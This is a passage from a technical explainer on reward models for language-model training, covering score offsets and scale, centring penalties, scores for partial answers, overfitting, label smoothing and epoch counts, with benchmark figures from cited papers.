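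The generative model's lead on the other two benchmarks is weak evidence about the training objective, because the two models differed in many other ways. The generative model started from Qwen3-32B, while the one-token model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The generative model was trained by reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, and it could reason in writing before it answered. Its training also took 512 node-hours, compared with 24 for the one-token model, on nodes of eight H100 processors.

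The number of epochs probably explains none of the lead. The best version of the generative model came at step 170. At 128 prompts per step, one pass through the 33,000 examples takes about 258 steps, so that version was still on its first pass. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that generative models tolerate repeated data better.

Another one-token model, trained only to judge whether answers were helpful, is a more useful comparison. It scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 71.4 on JudgeBench, beating the Bradley-Terry model by 1.4 and 2.5 points. It had absolute targets and used pretrained weights instead of a random head, but its labels also differed because they came from answers on which all three annotators agreed. Training on many principles and naming a suitable one at test time added another 3.7 and 4.9 points. When the researchers gave the many-principles model the same principle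 for every test question, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, about level with the helpfulness model. Most of the improvement over Bradley-Terry on JudgeBench therefore seems to come from telling the model what to judge. JudgeBench is small, about the size of PrincipleBench, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

*RRC* (2026) controls more of these factors by training a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, both starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but only marginally better than the scalar model when the probability of its verdict was used as the score in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to generative models learning to make comparative judgements, while reinforcement learning needs graded scores.

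Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit in their own reinforcement learning experiments. Training Qwen3-32B against their generative model raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training against the Bradley-Terry model raised it only to 47.5. Again, only the generative model received a principle suited to each prompt.

### A label that gives no reason

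If naming the principle helps so much, the information missing from the label may matter more than the loss. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, makes this argument. An annotator weighs several qualities, and their importance depends on the prompt. In a factual answer, for example, accuracy matters far more than politeness. The label records only which answer won, not why. A Bradley-Terry model has to infer the reasons from many pairs, so it may reward detail or politeness where they are irrelevant, as the toy model did with length. The paper adds that a model that doesn't write out its reasoning has difficulty checking a mathematical answer and may rely on how detailed the solution looks.

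Generative models have a similar problem if training rewards only the verdict. There are two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. The researchers compared models' critiques with those written by people and found many correct verdicts with flawed critiques: 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a seven-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, this mismatch was very rare. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the comparing, a valid point that no annotator had raised could count against a critique, and the researchers checked the method by hand on only 49 samples.

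They then gave their own model extra reward when its verdict was right and its main arguments matched those in a human critique. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so a second model estimated the match for those examples. For a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent. The model, the preference pairs and the training algorithm stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that training on the label alone had limited the model's accuracy.

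The results give less support to the idea that a reward head is itself a handicap. Three scalar models with eight billion parameters averaged between 65.7 and 68.7 per cent on the same benchmarks, all above the improved generative model. The order reversed at larger sizes, where a 32-billion-parameter generative model scored 73.0 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter scalar model scored 71.8. These models had different starting points and training data, so neither result isolates the effect of the reward head.

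### Lambert's own objection

In February 2024, soon after the podcast, Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a loss for sorting good from bad "is very simple" and that language researchers had been training classifiers for a long time, which is a reason to doubt that the objective is hard at all. In the post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, he was encouraging people to study reward models, since the simple loss makes them a convenient way to understand preference data.

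None of the experiments above found that the loss failed to train, but older text classifiers had an easier task. A spam filter sorts the kind of email it was trained on, while a reward model has to score answers from a policy that changes in response to those scores.

In the same post, Lambert also writes that "we don't know the most basic things about how reward models work", and illustrates this by scoring a sentence as it grows word by word. A public reward model gave a score of 2.17 to "I love to" and −0.39 to "I love to walk". Later in the sentence, the version ending in "what do you" scored 2.38, while the finished question scored 1.30.

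Reward models' scores for unfinished answers can vary wildly, at least partly because their training differs from SFT. Next-token training has a target at every position, so it covers every unfinished version of an answer, as does training an outcome reward model. The pairwise loss uses only the score at the last token of each answer, so if all the answers in the data are complete, nothing in training determines what an unfinished one should score. A policy sometimes reaches its length limit in the middle of an answer, and Lambert reports that developers commonly give such answers much less weight in PPO because their scores are so erratic. His test covered one sentence and one public model, and he assumed that companies such as Anthropic and Google had much better reward models.

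## Scores without a fixed zero or scale

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected answers 5.1 and 4.1 on one prompt, and −2 and −3 on another. The score gap is 1 in both cases, so the pairwise loss is 0.313 for both. The loss is therefore no basis for concluding that the first prompt got two good answers and the second got two bad ones.

### A free constant for every prompt

Write s(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. If we add c(x) to every score, the gap between two answers to the same prompt becomes

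[s(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [s(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)

which is the old gap. The loss depends only on the gaps, so it stays the same on every pair. Lambert points out that adding one constant to all scores leaves every preference probability unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, allow a different constant for each prompt, which works because the two answers in a pair share a prompt.

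More pairs of the same kind can't determine the zero point for each prompt. With a linear reward head, any part of the hidden state that is the same for all answers to a prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as does the head's constant b. The trained model's zero point on a given prompt therefore depends on its starting weights and on how the network generalises from other prompts.

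Annotators could give the scores for different prompts a shared zero by comparing answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid this. They prove, under assumptions about how quality varies, that two answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two answers to the same prompt, so annotators label more of these pairs correctly. With enough such comparisons, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined. But annotators would have to decide whether a good explanation of why the sky is blue is better than a mediocre proof, and the reward model might learn which prompts annotators like.

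### What sets the scale

Multiplying all scores by 2 changes the loss. A gap of 1 in favour of the first answer becomes 2, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers that answer rises from 0.731 to 0.881. If 73.1 per cent of annotators prefer the first answer, the new prediction is overconfident, and the average loss on that pair rises from 0.582 to 0.665.

The scale therefore depends on how much annotators disagree. If b measures the spread of their misjudgements, the probability that Sun and colleagues derive for preferring answer A to answer B is

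P(A beats B) = σ((true value of A − true value of B) / b)

Annotators' choices depend on the ratio of the true difference in quality between two answers to the spread in the annotators' judgments. A true difference of 1 with a spread of 1 produces the same choices as a true difference of 2 with a spread of 2, so the data can't distinguish them. The score is effectively measured in units of that spread. If a team hired more careful annotators and halved the spread, the score gaps in a reward model fitted to their choices would double for the same answers. The spread probably also varies by topic. If so, a gap of 1 between two programs would represent a different amount of quality from a gap of 1 between two poems.

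Labels also give much more accurate estimates of small gaps than of large ones. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, the error in a gap is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p). An error of 0.001 in the probability shifts a gap of 0 by only 0.004, but a gap of 5 by 0.15. They conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality. This conflicts somewhat with their case for comparisons across prompts, which relies on larger differences. Labels on distant pairs show more reliably which answer is better, but are less useful for estimating how much better it is.

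All this requires conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs, since without them the loss has no stopping point.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often need only the order of the answers, in which case the scale of the scores doesn't matter. They require the learned score to put any two answers in the same order as the true score, so the learned score can be any strictly increasing function of the true one. Such a function may badly distort the preference probabilities, but the same answer still scores highest.

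Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case where only the order of the scores matters. A policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Cubing every score would not change which answer it returns. Sun and colleagues also mention contextual bandits, problems in which a system makes a single choice in each situation and receives a reward for it. Without any penalty, the best policy for these problems always picks the highest-scoring answer, so it also depends only on the order.

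Their condition is stronger than best-of-n sampling needs, because it also covers the order of answers to different prompts. Labels on same-prompt pairs don't directly test that order.

They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators must agree with the true order too, provided annotators are more reliable on pairs that are further apart. The guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice. Suppose annotators are right at least 97.4 per cent of the time on every pair, and a model agrees with 99.75 per cent of their labels, which is possible only if they almost never make mistakes. The theorem then guarantees the true order for only 75 per cent of pairs. In early 2024, Lambert reported agreement of 65 to 75 per cent, far below what the theorem requires. The argument for best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on the theorem, because it follows directly from taking the maximum.

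Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, usually minus a penalty, so the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose three answers to a prompt have scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that writes the worst and the best answer equally often averages 1.5, while one that always writes the middle answer averages 1. If we replace each score with its square root, the order of the answers stays the same, but the first policy now averages about 0.87 and the second still averages 1.

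### What policy training does with the zero and the scale

Eisenstein and colleagues write the usual goal of policy training as

average score − λ × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the scores raises the average by the average of c(x) over the prompts. The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so this amount is the same for every policy, and the best policy doesn't change.

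Doubling the scores gives

2 × average score − λ × distance = 2 × (average score − (λ/2) × distance)

Doubling all scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, because multiplying the whole objective by 2 doesn't change which policy is best.

A case with only two possible answers shows the size of the effect. Let q be the starting model's probability of writing the better-scored answer, p the trained policy's, and d the score gap. Setting the derivative of the goal to zero gives

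log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + d/λ

If q is 0.5, λ is 1 and the gap is 1, the best policy produces the better-scored answer 73.1 per cent of the time. Doubling the scores or halving λ raises this to 88.1 per cent. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore lead to different policies under the same penalty, and a team that replaces one with the other has to retune the penalty.

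Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change which policy is best, but it can still make training noisier. In its basic form, policy training multiplies each sampled answer's score by the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. With scores of 5.1 and 4.1, it pushes the probabilities of both answers up, and with −2 and −3 it pushes both down. These shared pushes average out over many samples, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, but a batch contains only a few answers to each prompt. PPO reduces the noise by training a value model, a network that predicts the score an answer will get, and subtracting this prediction from the actual score. The value model then has to learn the reward model's arbitrary zero for every prompt.

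### Thresholds, other prompts and several reward models

Other uses do depend on the zero. If a developer fine-tunes only on answers that score above 0, they keep both answers to the first prompt in the opening example and neither answer to the second, although the two pairs had the same loss. Rejection sampling is safe when developers keep the best answers to each prompt, but not when they keep the top tenth of all answers across prompts. Similarly, a lower average score on medical questions than on recipes doesn't show that a policy is worse at medicine. Developers can compare two policies' average scores on the same prompts because the constants cancel.

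Developers sometimes add the scores of several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. The constants don't affect the order of answers within a prompt, but the scales affect how much each model counts in the total. Suppose the helpfulness model scores answer A 3 points above answer B, and the safety model scores B 1 point above A. Answer A wins by 2. If the helpfulness model's scores were a quarter as large, answer B would win by 0.25, although neither model's ranking of any pair would have changed.

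Taking the minimum score is worse, because even the constants added to each model's scores can change the winner. Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them −2 and 0. The minimum is −2 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. If the second model added 10 to all its scores on this prompt, it would give 8 and 10. The minimums would then be 1 and 0, and A would win. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined five reward models into an ensemble. They hoped that a cautious summary of the scores would be harder for a policy to exploit, but they note that medians and minimums are meaningless if each model has its own constants. Their factuality models did not have this problem because they learned from labels on single texts instead of pairs.

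### Centring and normalising

Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by adding a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + η (s⁺ + s⁻)²

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in a formula that training is supposed to maximise, which would reward large sums. Swift, a training library, documents it as part of a loss, as here.)

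The pair with scores of 5.1 and 4.1 has a sum of 9.2. With η at 0.01, the penalty is 0.85, and its gradient of 0.184 pushes both scores down equally, so it doesn't directly affect the gap. If training could move the two scores freely, they would settle at 0.5 and −0.5, with the gap still 1 and the pairwise loss still 0.313. In a real network the scores share weights, so the penalty can interfere with the ranking, which is one reason to keep η small.

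Rankings of three or more answers create a small conflict even without shared weights. If the scores are 1, 0 and −1, the three pairs sum to 1, 0 and −1, so the penalty pulls the best score down and the worst score up.

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes the penalty as center_rewards_coefficient. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, including the 2026 version, recommends a value of 0.01 but lists the option as off by default. Swift also leaves it off. The TRL documentation also mentions a simpler method, subtracting a trained model's average score from its scores. This shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount, so the differences between prompts remain.

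A centred score still does not measure absolute quality, because the penalty puts zero halfway between the scores of the two answers that annotators compared. If all the answers to an easy prompt are excellent and all the answers to a hard one are wrong, the penalty pulls both sets of scores towards zero. It also does not limit the scale, since scores of 10 and −10 sum to zero.

Developers can instead leave the reward model alone and normalise its scores during policy training. GRPO, which was described earlier as a way to train generative reward models, samples several answers to each prompt (16 in one configuration in Hugging Face's documentation), subtracts their average score and usually divides by the standard deviation of the scores. With two answers, these steps turn scores of 5.1 and 4.1 into 1 and −1, and do the same to −2 and −3. Because of the division, doubling the scores has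 no effect, so a given penalty works much the same way with reward models of different scales.

The division also turns scores of 1.00 and 0.99 into 1 and −1, so a trivial difference, which may be pure noise, counts as much as a large one. RLOO, a related algorithm, subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt and doesn't have to divide by anything. Without division, it removes the constant and keeps the sizes of the gaps.

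### Scores for unfinished answers

The loss determines the score gaps between complete answers, but it doesn't directly train the scores of unfinished ones. In Lambert's word-by-word test in Interconnects, the score moved by an average of 1.17 at each step. A gap of that size between two complete answers would mean that 76 per cent of annotators preferred one to the other. The sentence he tested reads more like a user's message than a chatbot's answer, which may have made the scores more erratic.

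*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, Meta, April 2026) measured the same problem on a large preference dataset and proposed a remedy. The remedy aims to make the score at each token equal the average final score of answers that begin with the text up to that token. For example, if half the answers beginning "The sky is blue because" end up with a score of 2 and half with 0, the score after "because" should be 1.

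Nikulkov trains for this by adding two penalties to the pairwise loss. The lookahead penalty is the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the average of the possible final scores, so this penalty pulls the score after "because" towards 1. The smoothness penalty is the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens, since most tokens barely affect an answer's quality. Both penalties hold the later score fixed, so training moves the earlier score towards it.

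Value models learn in much the same way, either from the final reward, as in the lookahead penalty, or from their own prediction one step later, as in the smoothness penalty. The method needs no new labels and no change to the network.

The experiments used seven base models and Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth of the pairs held out for testing. The table gives agreement for four of the base models, both on complete answers and when the reward model was given only the first half of each answer.

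| Base model | Complete, standard loss | Complete, with penalties | First half, standard loss | First half, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

With the standard loss, most models did little better than chance on half-finished answers. The penalties improved accuracy on these answers considerably in the larger models and had almost no effect on complete answers. (The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 50 to 88.9 per cent, but those figures come from different base models.) The first halves evidently contained plenty of information about which answer was better, but standard training did not teach the network to reflect it in the score. The gain was smaller on other data. On half-finished answers from Anthropic's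 helpfulness and harmlessness data, the Llama model trained on Skywork with the penalties reached 58 per cent agreement, compared with 50 for the standard model.

The penalties have to be weak. In tests on the Llama model with only the lookahead penalty, agreement on complete answers was 92.7 per cent at a weight of 0.01 but 72.8 per cent at a weight of 1. Nikulkov says that agreement falls faster if the software doesn't hold the target fixed, but the paper's printed figures show the opposite. At a weight of 1, agreement was higher, at 83.8 per cent, when the target was free to move. Holding the target fixed made no real difference at 0.01, the weight Nikulkov used in the main experiments.

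More coherent scores can help to locate a mistake. In Nikulkov's example, an answer lists the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, and the score falls sharply at the wrong number. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best other model trained without labels on each step. The best model trained with such labels scored 78.3, so coherent scores are a poor substitute for them.

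A reward model of this kind can also replace PPO's separate value model. Using one frozen network for both jobs cut peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent, while scores from an independent reward model stayed similar. Another version, which trains a small add-on for the value predictions, saved as much memory but no time. In a comparison judged by a language model, the answers from this version's final policy did not differ significantly from those of an ordinary PPO policy.

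Nikulkov also found that the scores at each point in an answer only approximate the averages they should equal. Early scores are too low for chosen answers and too high for rejected ones. The scores also depend on the assumption that the rest of the answer will resemble the training data, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

Each of the new penalties compares two scores on the same prompt x, so adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the score at every token leaves the whole loss unchanged. The zero is therefore still not fixed. If one answer scores 2 at its halfway point and an answer to another prompt scores 1 at its own, we still can't tell from the scores which answer is going better.

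## Overfitting and scores that grow too large

When 75 of 100 annotators prefer the same answer, the best score gap is ln 3, the 1.10 found earlier. The average loss there is 0.562, and no pair of scores can lower it, because 25 annotators prefer the other answer. At a gap of 3, the loss on each majority vote falls to 0.049, but the loss on each minority vote rises to 3.049 and the average rises to 0.799. Giving both answers the same score would result in a lower average loss of 0.693.

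The gap settles at 1.10 because the gradients from the two groups of votes cancel there. Each of the 75 majority votes widens the gap with a gradient of 0.25, each of the 25 minority votes narrows it with a gradient of 0.75, and 75 × 0.25 equals 25 × 0.75. Without the minority votes, training would keep widening the gap past 1.10.

### One vote per pair

Suppose annotators instead label 100 different pairs once each, picking the better answer in 75 and the worse one in 25. A network that can distinguish all 200 answers can score the picked answer 5 points above the other in every pair, including the 25 mislabeled ones, which gives a loss of 0.007. With gaps of 10 the loss is 0.00005, and it keeps approaching zero as the gaps grow but never reaches it.

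Overly large score gaps raise the loss on new pairs. Suppose the model agrees with annotators on 75 per cent of held-out pairs and always scores one answer 5 points above the other. Its average loss on those pairs is 1.257, more than twice what it would be with gaps of 1.10. Agreement is 75 per cent in both cases, so a team that tracks only agreement won't notice that the model has become overconfident.

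Wrong labels also account for a growing share of the gradient as training continues. Suppose the model has learned a general sense of quality and scores the better answer 2 points higher in all 100 pairs. The 75 correct labels have a gradient of 0.119 each and the 25 wrong ones 0.881 each, so the wrong labels account for 71 per cent of the total. If the network could use only features that all the pairs share, the wrong labels would pull the gaps back to about 1.10. But a network with billions of weights can also learn an odd phrase in one mislabelled pair and reverse the order of that pair alone. Once it has done this for all 25, the wrong labels no longer limit the other gaps, which can keep growing.

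The gaps grow more slowly as they widen, however, because the gradient shrinks. If training could move a pair's gap directly, with a step size of 1, going from 5 to 6 would take about 256 steps and going from 6 to 7 about 694. Real runs have a limited number of steps, and many gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Scores therefore don't explode, even though there is no point at which the gaps stop growing.

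### Repeated answers and the one-epoch rule

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when the developers scattered the pairs from each ranking through the dataset. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one epoch can train the network on the same answer at eight separate steps, which is close to eight epochs on that text. The pairs from a ranking are also consistent with each other. The top answer is preferred in all eight of its pairs, so none of them pushes its score down.

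Batching all the pairs from a prompt replaces the eight steps with a single update. It also saves computation, since the network runs nine times, once per answer, instead of 72 times, twice for each of the 36 pairs. The formula for each pair stayed the same, so the overfitting came from how the developers had presented the data.

Many developers train reward models for only one epoch to limit overfitting. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) report in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that reward models get worse after the first epoch, and trace the problem to answers that annotators have rarely compared. They analyse a simple case in which each answer has its own score and no network connects the scores.

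Suppose 100 annotators have voted on one pair of answers, 75 to 25, and one annotator has voted on another. Each vote moves its pair's score gap by 0.1 times the gradient. After one epoch, the first pair's gap is about 0.96, near its best value of 1.10, and the second pair's gap is 0.05. In later epochs the first gap settles, but the second keeps growing because that pair has no opposing votes. It overtakes the first after about 30 epochs and reaches about 2.2 after 100 epochs, so the model becomes more confident about the pair with one vote than about the pair with 100 votes.

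Stopping after one epoch prevents this, since a pair with one vote has then had only one small update to its score gap. A neural network needs far fewer than 30 epochs to overfit in the same way, because changes to its shared weights can change one pair's gap by a large amount. The error matters most when a policy is trained against the scores, since training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, and some of those score high only because of a lucky vote.

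### Labels that move towards the model

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose changes the labels as well as the model. Each label y starts at 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. With d as the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss is

loss = −[y log σ(d) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(d))]

With y at 1 this is the ordinary pairwise loss. With y at 0.75 it has a minimum at a gap of 1.10, even for a single pair. After each epoch, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

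new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × σ(d)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

In the example, with β at 0.5, the label on the pair with one vote falls from 1 to 0.76 after the first epoch, then to 0.64 and 0.58. The label meets the model's prediction before that prediction has changed much, and the score gap stops growing at about 0.10. On the pair with 100 votes, the model's prediction is already close to 75 per cent by the end of the first epoch. The majority's labels fall towards that figure and the minority's rise, so their average hardly changes, and the gap settles at about 1.02.

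The model therefore keeps what it learned from many votes and changes little for pairs it has seldom seen. Earlier "pessimistic" methods lowered the estimated score of rarely seen answers with a similar aim. Zhu and colleagues report that their algorithm also did better than the usual training in experiments.

The method is harder to justify when each pair has only one vote, as in most datasets. Whether a pair counts as rare then depends on how similarly the model treats it and other pairs. If annotators usually preferred longer answers, the model will predict that a shorter answer loses. The algorithm will then soften the label on a pair where the shorter answer was better, because it can't distinguish an unusual but correct label from a mistake.

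### Hidden states that spread apart

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* looks for the cause of overfitting inside the network. Apart from a constant, a score is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the length of the hidden state and the cosine of the angle between them. Since the weight vector's length barely changes, large scores must come from the hidden states. In two models with three billion parameters each, the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers grew throughout a single epoch. The distance also varied more from pair to pair, with a tail of pairs very far apart.

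The researchers argue that this growing spread is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty:

loss = pairwise loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

The average covers chosen and rejected answers together, and λ was 0.001 in the main tests.

The paper's explanation of the penalty doesn't match this formula. It says that BSR pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, so extreme scores are pulled hardest. But the gradient of a squared average is the same for every score in the batch, and it is zero for a pair with scores of 10 and −10. The gradient printed in the paper is for a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would limit the scale of the scores as well as centre them. The printed formula only centres them, and more loosely than the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues,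 which is applied to each pair separately.

For their first tests, the researchers used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of annotators, so that they knew the intended ranking of every answer. They trained a standard reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from 17 language models. Its agreement with ArmoRM fell when other language models wrote the answers, but hardly changed when the prompts were new. It agreed with ArmoRM on 85.0 per cent of new pairs of answers to the training prompts, and on 85.3 per cent of pairs when the same 17 models answered new prompts, a figure calculated from the paper's rank correlation. When four other language models wrote the answers, agreement was about 80 per cent on the training prompts and 79 per cent on new ones.

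The researchers also compared BSR with three other changes to the loss. The first, a hinge loss, stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size. The second adds terms that push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should make the spread worse. The third divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores, √(s⁺² + s⁻²). The table gives agreement on new prompts with unfamiliar writers, again converted from rank correlations.

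| Base model | Standard | Hinge | Extra push | Divided by size | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75.3 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.4 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |

The extra push lowered agreement in all four models, as the researchers had predicted, and BSR raised it by up to about one point. The hinge loss is the most direct test of whether the lack of a stopping point causes the harm, because it adds one. It helped slightly in one model, made no difference in two and lowered agreement by a point in the fourth. If unlimited gaps were the main reason for the failures on unfamiliar writers, the hinge loss should have helped more.

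Dividing the gap by the size of the scores did worst. The divided gap can't exceed √2, so the model can't give the chosen answer a probability above 0.804, however clearly better that answer is. Evidently the size of the scores carries necessary information, and this hard limit removes too much of it.

### What BSR changes at eight billion parameters

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with BSR on the Skywork preference data and compared it with Skywork's published model, which uses the standard loss. They tested both models on RM-Bench, which varies both the style and the correctness of the answers. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs, and the right answer does in the easy pairs.

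| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The standard model scored below chance on hard pairs, so style outweighed correctness slightly more often than not. BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs by up to 7.9 points but lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, and the overall score stayed the same. The model seems to rely less on style without judging better in general. The trade may still be worthwhile. The paper cites RM-Bench's finding that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the scores will do, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing.

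Another measurement points to overfitting in the standard model. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states uses. For the standard model it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, while for the BSR model it was about 33 on both. The standard model apparently represented its training answers in fewer dimensions than it used for new ones. However, Skywork trained one of the two models and the researchers trained the other, so settings other than the penalty may have contributed to the difference.

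In reinforcement learning, the clearest effect was on answer length. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers and the win rate is corrected for length.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
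| Trained with the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 1,337 | 9.02 |

The BSR policy's answers were 40 per cent shorter than the starting model's. The paper's abstract also reports a 7 per cent gain in win rate, relative to a baseline of 8.41 per cent. That is a difference of 0.61 percentage points, or about five of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, which could easily be chance.

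An earlier experiment with smaller reward models gives better evidence that BSR improves answer quality, at least as measured by ArmoRM. ArmoRM's scores for the policy's answers levelled off in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with BSR.

### One, two or three epochs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, including Lambert, provide the broadest evidence on the one-epoch rule in *RewardBench 2* (2025). They trained 120 reward models with the standard loss, for one to three epochs and at three learning rates. On their benchmark, a reward model must score a correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns about 25. The table gives average scores for the 15 runs in their published comparison of epochs. The Tülu data contain about 270,000 pairs and the Skywork data about 80,000.

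| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In four of the five rows, two epochs of training gave results 0.3 to 3.5 points better than one. A third epoch never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, one epoch was best, consistent with the one-epoch rule, and each further epoch lowered the result by about three points.

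The first three rows use the same base model and data, and in these rows the number of epochs seems to matter mainly through how far training moves the weights in total. Three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ both gave 60.0. As the product of learning rate and number of epochs increases, the nine scores rise almost steadily to a peak of 63.5 at 6 × 10⁻⁶, then fall to 49.8. Nine runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits a model that first learns what the pairs have in common and then starts to fit their peculiarities. A developer who uses a high learning rate may pass the peak during the first epoch and conclude that a second is always harmful.

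The Ties part of the benchmark comes close to testing for overconfidence by using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must keep the score differences among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones. At the highest learning rate, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one epoch to 31.1 after three. At 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the same data, it rose from 51.7 to 58.2, even though the overall average had begun to fall by the third epoch. More training therefore doesn't always produce large, arbitrary gaps between equally good answers.

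### Whether training is unstable

Training shows little sign of instability. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs that scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair that scored 72.9 and 71.9. They also trained some models on data with reversed preferences, and one of these scored 6.1. Guessing would have scored about 25, so training must have successfully taught that model to prefer wrong answers, as its labels specified.

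Training also doesn't depend on finding one exact learning rate. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ worked in preliminary tests. Malik and colleagues' worst rate lies inside that range, and after one epoch it scored 4.4 points below their best, so a rate can work and still waste much of the data. Researchers seldom publish runs that fail outright, which probably makes training look somewhat more reliable than it is. Even so, the evidence suggests that training with the pairwise loss is stable but tends to produce overconfidence, and that it leads to overfitting if it goes on too long.

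Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. In the earlier example, where the model agreed with 75 per cent of held-out labels and always had a gap of 5, dividing all its scores by 4.55 would reduce the gaps to 1.10 and the held-out loss to 0.562 without changing the order of the answers.

Dividing the scores this way cannot correct their order if overfitting has made it less accurate. Malik and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, which depends only on the order of the scores. The model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate averaged 48.0 across the tasks tested, while eight others, trained normally from the same family of base models, averaged between 51.2 and 53.8. As a reward for PPO, it did as well as the rest, raising the policy's average from 54.1 to 60.2, compared with 59.5 to 60.7 for the others. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint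 from each set of PPO runs, so these figures would not show any decline later in training.

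## What a preference label leaves out

An annotator who picks the Rayleigh answer over the vague one may be certain or nearly guessing. They may find the difference large or tiny, and may care mainly about accuracy or mainly about tone. The dataset records only which answer they chose, so the pairwise loss treats all these cases the same.

### How often annotators agree

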